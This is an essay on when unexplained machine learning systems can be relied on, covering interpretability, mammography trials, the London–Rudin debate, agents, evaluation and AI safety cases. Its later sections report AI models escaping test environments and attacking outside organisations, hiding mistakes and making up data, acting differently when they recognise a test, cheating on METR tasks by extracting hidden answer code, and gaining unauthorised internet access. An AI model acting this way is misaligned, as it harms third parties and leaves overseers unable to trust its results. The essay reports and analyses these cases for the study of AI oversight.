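Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers. They can read every parameter, but a single number inside a network usually contributes to many unrelated computations. So they often train a second network to express the first network's activity as a combination of "features", each ideally with a meaning people can recognise.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence because they changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change, as Rachel Jurd's team did with etomidate in mice. The model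 also added 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, not these two paths.

Lindsey's team said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features only approximate the model's activity, so some of the computation remains unexplained. A team at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that a much simpler classifier was better than features at detecting harmful requests of a kind not used in training. The team moved some of its effort to other research.

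Simon and colleagues describe the field as split between people who want a full explanation and people who want tools for particular problems. In April 2026 they called it "largely a qualitative science", and it had no agreed definition of a feature. Cheng quotes Anthropic's team comparing its position to routinely flying 747s while understanding aviation as the Wright brothers did. The comparison may overstate the field's understanding, since the Wrights had a tested formula for lift.

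### How a system will behave in new conditions

When conditions change only slightly, researchers can sometimes find an empirical rule. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test, but the best models on the old test were generally still the best. The old scores were therefore useful for choosing a model, though they underestimated how often it would be wrong on the new photographs.

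Larger changes have produced behaviour that no theory predicted. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

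Interpretability later helped to explain this. In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI compared models before and after similar training and found that a feature associated with morally dubious characters had become more active. Strengthening this feature made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the altered model behave better. They looked for such a feature because Betley's team had already found the behaviour.

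## When an unexplained machine learning system can be relied on

Steam engines, aspirin and ether are useful precedents for relying on deep learning only if it shares whatever made relying on them reasonable. Whether it does depends on the system. Similar training methods can produce a program that searches for proofs, one that reads mammograms, and one that runs commands on other people's computers, and people can check some of these far better than others.

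### What made reliance reasonable

People who sensibly relied on something they could not explain usually had most of these advantages:

- Many comparable trials. Cornish mine owners had monthly figures for their engines, and ISIS-2 had more than 17,000 patients.
- Failures that showed quickly. A mine flooded when its pump stopped. Doctors took decades to connect aspirin with Reye's syndrome.
- Bounded harm. Too much chloroform killed one patient at a time.
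- Use within the tested range. NASA gave this up when it launched *Challenger* in freezing weather.
- The option to withdraw. An anaesthetist can turn off the vapour, and Merck could stop selling rofecoxib.
- An object that does not alter its behaviour because someone is testing it. Platelets respond to aspirin in the same way inside a trial and outside. Patients may not, which is one reason researchers use placebos.

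These conditions can partly substitute for one another. A system that completes n trials without a failure may still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so one that could do great harm needs far more trials than one whose mistakes are easy to undo. If someone checks every output, the system may need no trials.

| Condition | Prover with a proof checker | Mammogram classifier | Agent with tools |
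|---|---|---|---|
| Many comparable trials | Not needed | Yes | Many runs, but of varied tasks |
| Failures show quickly | Yes | Partly: a missed cancer can take two years to appear | Not if the agent hides them |
| Bounded harm | Yes | Mostly, though one fault can affect every patient screened | Only while containment holds |
| Use within the tested range | Not needed | If the machines and patients are similar | Often not |
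| Option to withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not from what it has already done |
| Same behaviour under test | Not needed | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |

### Proofs and protein structures

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a neural network to search for proofs and a proof assistant called Lean to check them. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Nobody can fully explain how the network picks its steps, but this hardly matters, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. Users of the simplex algorithm also rely on a check of the answer rather than on the method that found it.

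Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches the original problem. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a careless translation can lead to a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers. If someone translated "a is always at least as large as b" as "a − b is never negative" for natural numbers a and b, Lean would accept a proof of the translation even if the original claim were false.

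Checking a protein structure takes much longer. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks and gives a confidence score for each part. The best early evidence of its accuracy came from a 2020 contest in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. In a 2023 *Nature Methods* paper, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data. They found that even the most confident predictions had about twice the error of good experimental structures, and that about one in ten of those predictions was badly wrong. AlphaFold is accurate enough to help a biologist choose an experiment, but a chemist who wants a drug to fit a particular pocket in a protein should measure the pocket first.

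### A classifier for mammograms

In Sweden two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a randomized trial, called MASAI, of software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Among almost 106,000 women, radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings.

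Finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some grow too slowly to do any harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the result, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, is good evidence that the software did not make screening worse. Doctors had the same kind of evidence for aspirin after ISIS-2, and obtaining it did not require knowing which features of the images the network used.

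The evidence covers one software product, one make of mammography machine and Swedish radiologists, so it may not apply elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in three of five comparisons, their networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did significantly worse at hospitals they had not been trained on. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so recognising the hospital helped a network predict pneumonia during training but misled it elsewhere.

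### London and Rudin

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the use of opaque systems in medicine in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. Their theories of disease have often been incomplete or wrong, and treatments with convincing rationales have harmed people. He argued that medicine is therefore right to value careful tests of whether something works above explanations of how it works. If hospitals chose a less accurate system because people could understand it, patients' health would suffer. London still held that someone has to validate the system for a particular task, and that doctors should not treat the patterns it finds as causes.

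Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model is one that a person can read and follow. Her argument has two main parts:

1. An explanation added afterwards can't match the opaque model everywhere, or it would be the model. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10, and the user can't tell which those are.
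2. Where the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of arrests, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Her team found a rule that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or is any age with more than three. Anyone can see what this rule penalises and argue about it, and a defendant can spot errors in the inputs.

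London and Rudin disagree less than they appear to. London gives no reason to prefer an opaque model to an equally accurate interpretable one. His argument concerns cases where accuracy and interpretability conflict, and Rudin says they seldom do with this kind of data. But she wants developers to show that no interpretable model performs as well before anyone uses an opaque one, whereas London would accept an opaque model that has passed its tests.

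Rudin and London also disagree about what people gain by reading a model. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in the data only because hospitals gave patients with asthma intensive care. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern and others they couldn't see. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later used the case to argue for readable models. It supports Rudin, since reading the model revealed the danger before anyone was hurt. London could reply that the models predicted who would die under the usual care, not who could safely go home, and that a trial would have to test the latter, though some patients with asthma might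 have died in that trial.

London's standard also requires people to find out when the system is wrong. A court that wrongly keeps someone in jail never learns that he would have stayed out of trouble, so nobody can measure accuracy on the people it detains. The case for a readable rule is therefore stronger for detention decisions than for mammography. Rudin's proposal is harder to follow for large language models, because no one has built an interpretable model that does the same work. Following it would mean keeping language models out of some decisions.

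### Intellectual debt

A trial like MASAI assesses one system at a time. In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain (2022), a law professor at Harvard, considers what happens when there are many. He says that people who use an answer before they can explain it take on a debt, and that the explanation may come later or never. He does not object to every use of unexplained answers, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown.

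He thinks the debt compounds because AI systems produce data that other AI systems take in. His example is a pair of booksellers on Amazon in 2011. Each day one set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

A copy that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen found the cheaper copy on sale for slightly more than that. Zittrain points out that each seller's strategy was sensible on its own and probably involved no machine learning. Testing either rule alone would not have revealed the problem.

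Both pricing rules were simple, so the example shows the danger of rules interacting more than the danger of missing explanations. But their simplicity also let Eisen work them out from a few days of prices. If the sellers had used neural networks, he might have seen the prices rise without being able to say why, or whether they would stop.

Zittrain compares interactions among unexplained systems to drug interactions, and says the number of tests must grow exponentially as unexplained drugs multiply. That is true only if every combination matters. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, which someone might test, but they also form 161,700 groups of three. He recommends a "balance sheet" that records where institutions depend on unexplained answers, and he wants academics to be able to examine the data and algorithms behind them. A network that invents pizza recipes can stay unexplained, but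 one that makes health predictions should be a high priority for research.

### Agents with tools

An agent is an AI system, usually a language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending messages. People want agents for tasks nobody has set before, so ordinary use keeps taking them outside the range of tasks they were tested on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built to work for long periods, and the model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

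OpenAI could withdraw the model because it was still in limited internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story carried by DT Next, reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes. Without being told to, OpenAI's systems breached or tried to breach outside organisations in about a dozen incidents, and they also hid mistakes and made up data.

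A drug trial exposes only the people who enrol, but these incidents harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers therefore have to contain an agent before they can safely find out how it behaves. The hidden mistakes also make a record of successful runs less reliable, because it then includes failures that nobody noticed.

### Behaviour under test

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across a wide set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the smaller o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when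 the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they strengthened them. The models therefore behaved well partly because they reasoned that they were being tested.

A simple formula shows why this undermines testing. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't. The tests then give

measured rate = ra + (1 − r)b

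Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise, and recognises 90 per cent of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent, but its rate in real use is 10 per cent. Running more tests would only make the 1 per cent estimate more precise. If further training raises the share of tests it recognises to 99 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the model appears ten times safer. Apollo and OpenAI did not show that their training only made the model better at recognising tests, but they could not say how much of the improvement was real.

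METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, met a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR sets a model coding tasks and works out its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at over 100, lasting from a few minutes to a day. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could count these attempts in three ways:

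| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Outside the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend.

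Testers could see that Sol was cheating, which METR found reassuring because a developer that catches open misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether they have, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Fewer deaths made anaesthetists more confident in their methods, but a cleaner record for an agent could mean either that it has improved or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

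### "Essentially unprecedented"

Since 1846, anaesthetists have relied on drugs they could not explain, and the manufacturer of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states in the package leaflet that its mechanism is unknown. Amodei was therefore wrong to write in 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", if he meant that people had never before relied on something they could not explain. He also says that AI systems are "grown" more than built, as a plant is, but sugar-beet breeders produced far sweeter plants without a correct theory of inheritance. In a footnote he mentions many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, that people understand in principle but not in detail.

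Past experience may be a weaker guide to a machine learning system than it was to aspirin or the steam pump. The aspirin that doctors tested in 1988 was the same molecule that Bayer had sold in 1899, so nine decades of experience applied to the same drug. AI developers replace a model within months, and experience with the old model may not apply to the new one. People also use a single language model for medical questions, legal drafts and computer code, whereas a steam pump did one job that its owner could watch.

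Some machines behaved differently under test before language models did. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the limits for nitrogen oxide in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software for the purpose, so investigators could look for it and ask them about it, whereas nobody wrote the code that makes a language model act differently when it recognises a test. That difference may be new, and it is a good reason for Amodei's interest in looking inside models. He compares judging a model by its outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is not reliable.

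### Safety cases

Other industries manage a similar problem by asking the developer for an argument as well as test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a framework for AI with four kinds of argument: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. A developer who relies on the third kind has to account for models that recognise when they are being tested. An argument of the first kind avoids part of that difficulty, but only if the model isn't hiding its abilities, and it becomes harder to make as models improve.

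On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that an AI safety case will be hard to make as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

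The guidelines cover how developers train the model to behave, contain it, and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover deployment. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the rate exceeds a set threshold. This threshold deals directly with the problem that Apollo and OpenAI found, but it would miss a model that recognised tests without mentioning it. The automated graders that reward the model should not see its reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to write reasoning that only looks good.

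*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account of the checks on the argument itself. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Several senior leaders review it, and any of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These are sensible precautions against a flawed argument, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. DT Next reports that months before the July attacks, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time.

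In August, OpenAI was already keeping its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and got limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process, and a model needed a safety review to advance from each stage to the next, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

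Outside checks have developed more slowly. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups to examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed this but objected that the company had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are short pilots, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

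At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that perplexity would be one of the common measures. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a language model's loss, so a loss of 2 gives about 7.4. Like the loss, it is easy to measure but a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI wants other tests alongside it, and developers would have to rely mostly on those.

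Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. He also wants them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic delayed its next large training run from November to January.

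*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three proposals before Congress, each of which would create a regulator to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, still a bill on 4 December, would require approval before any release, as regulators already require for drugs.
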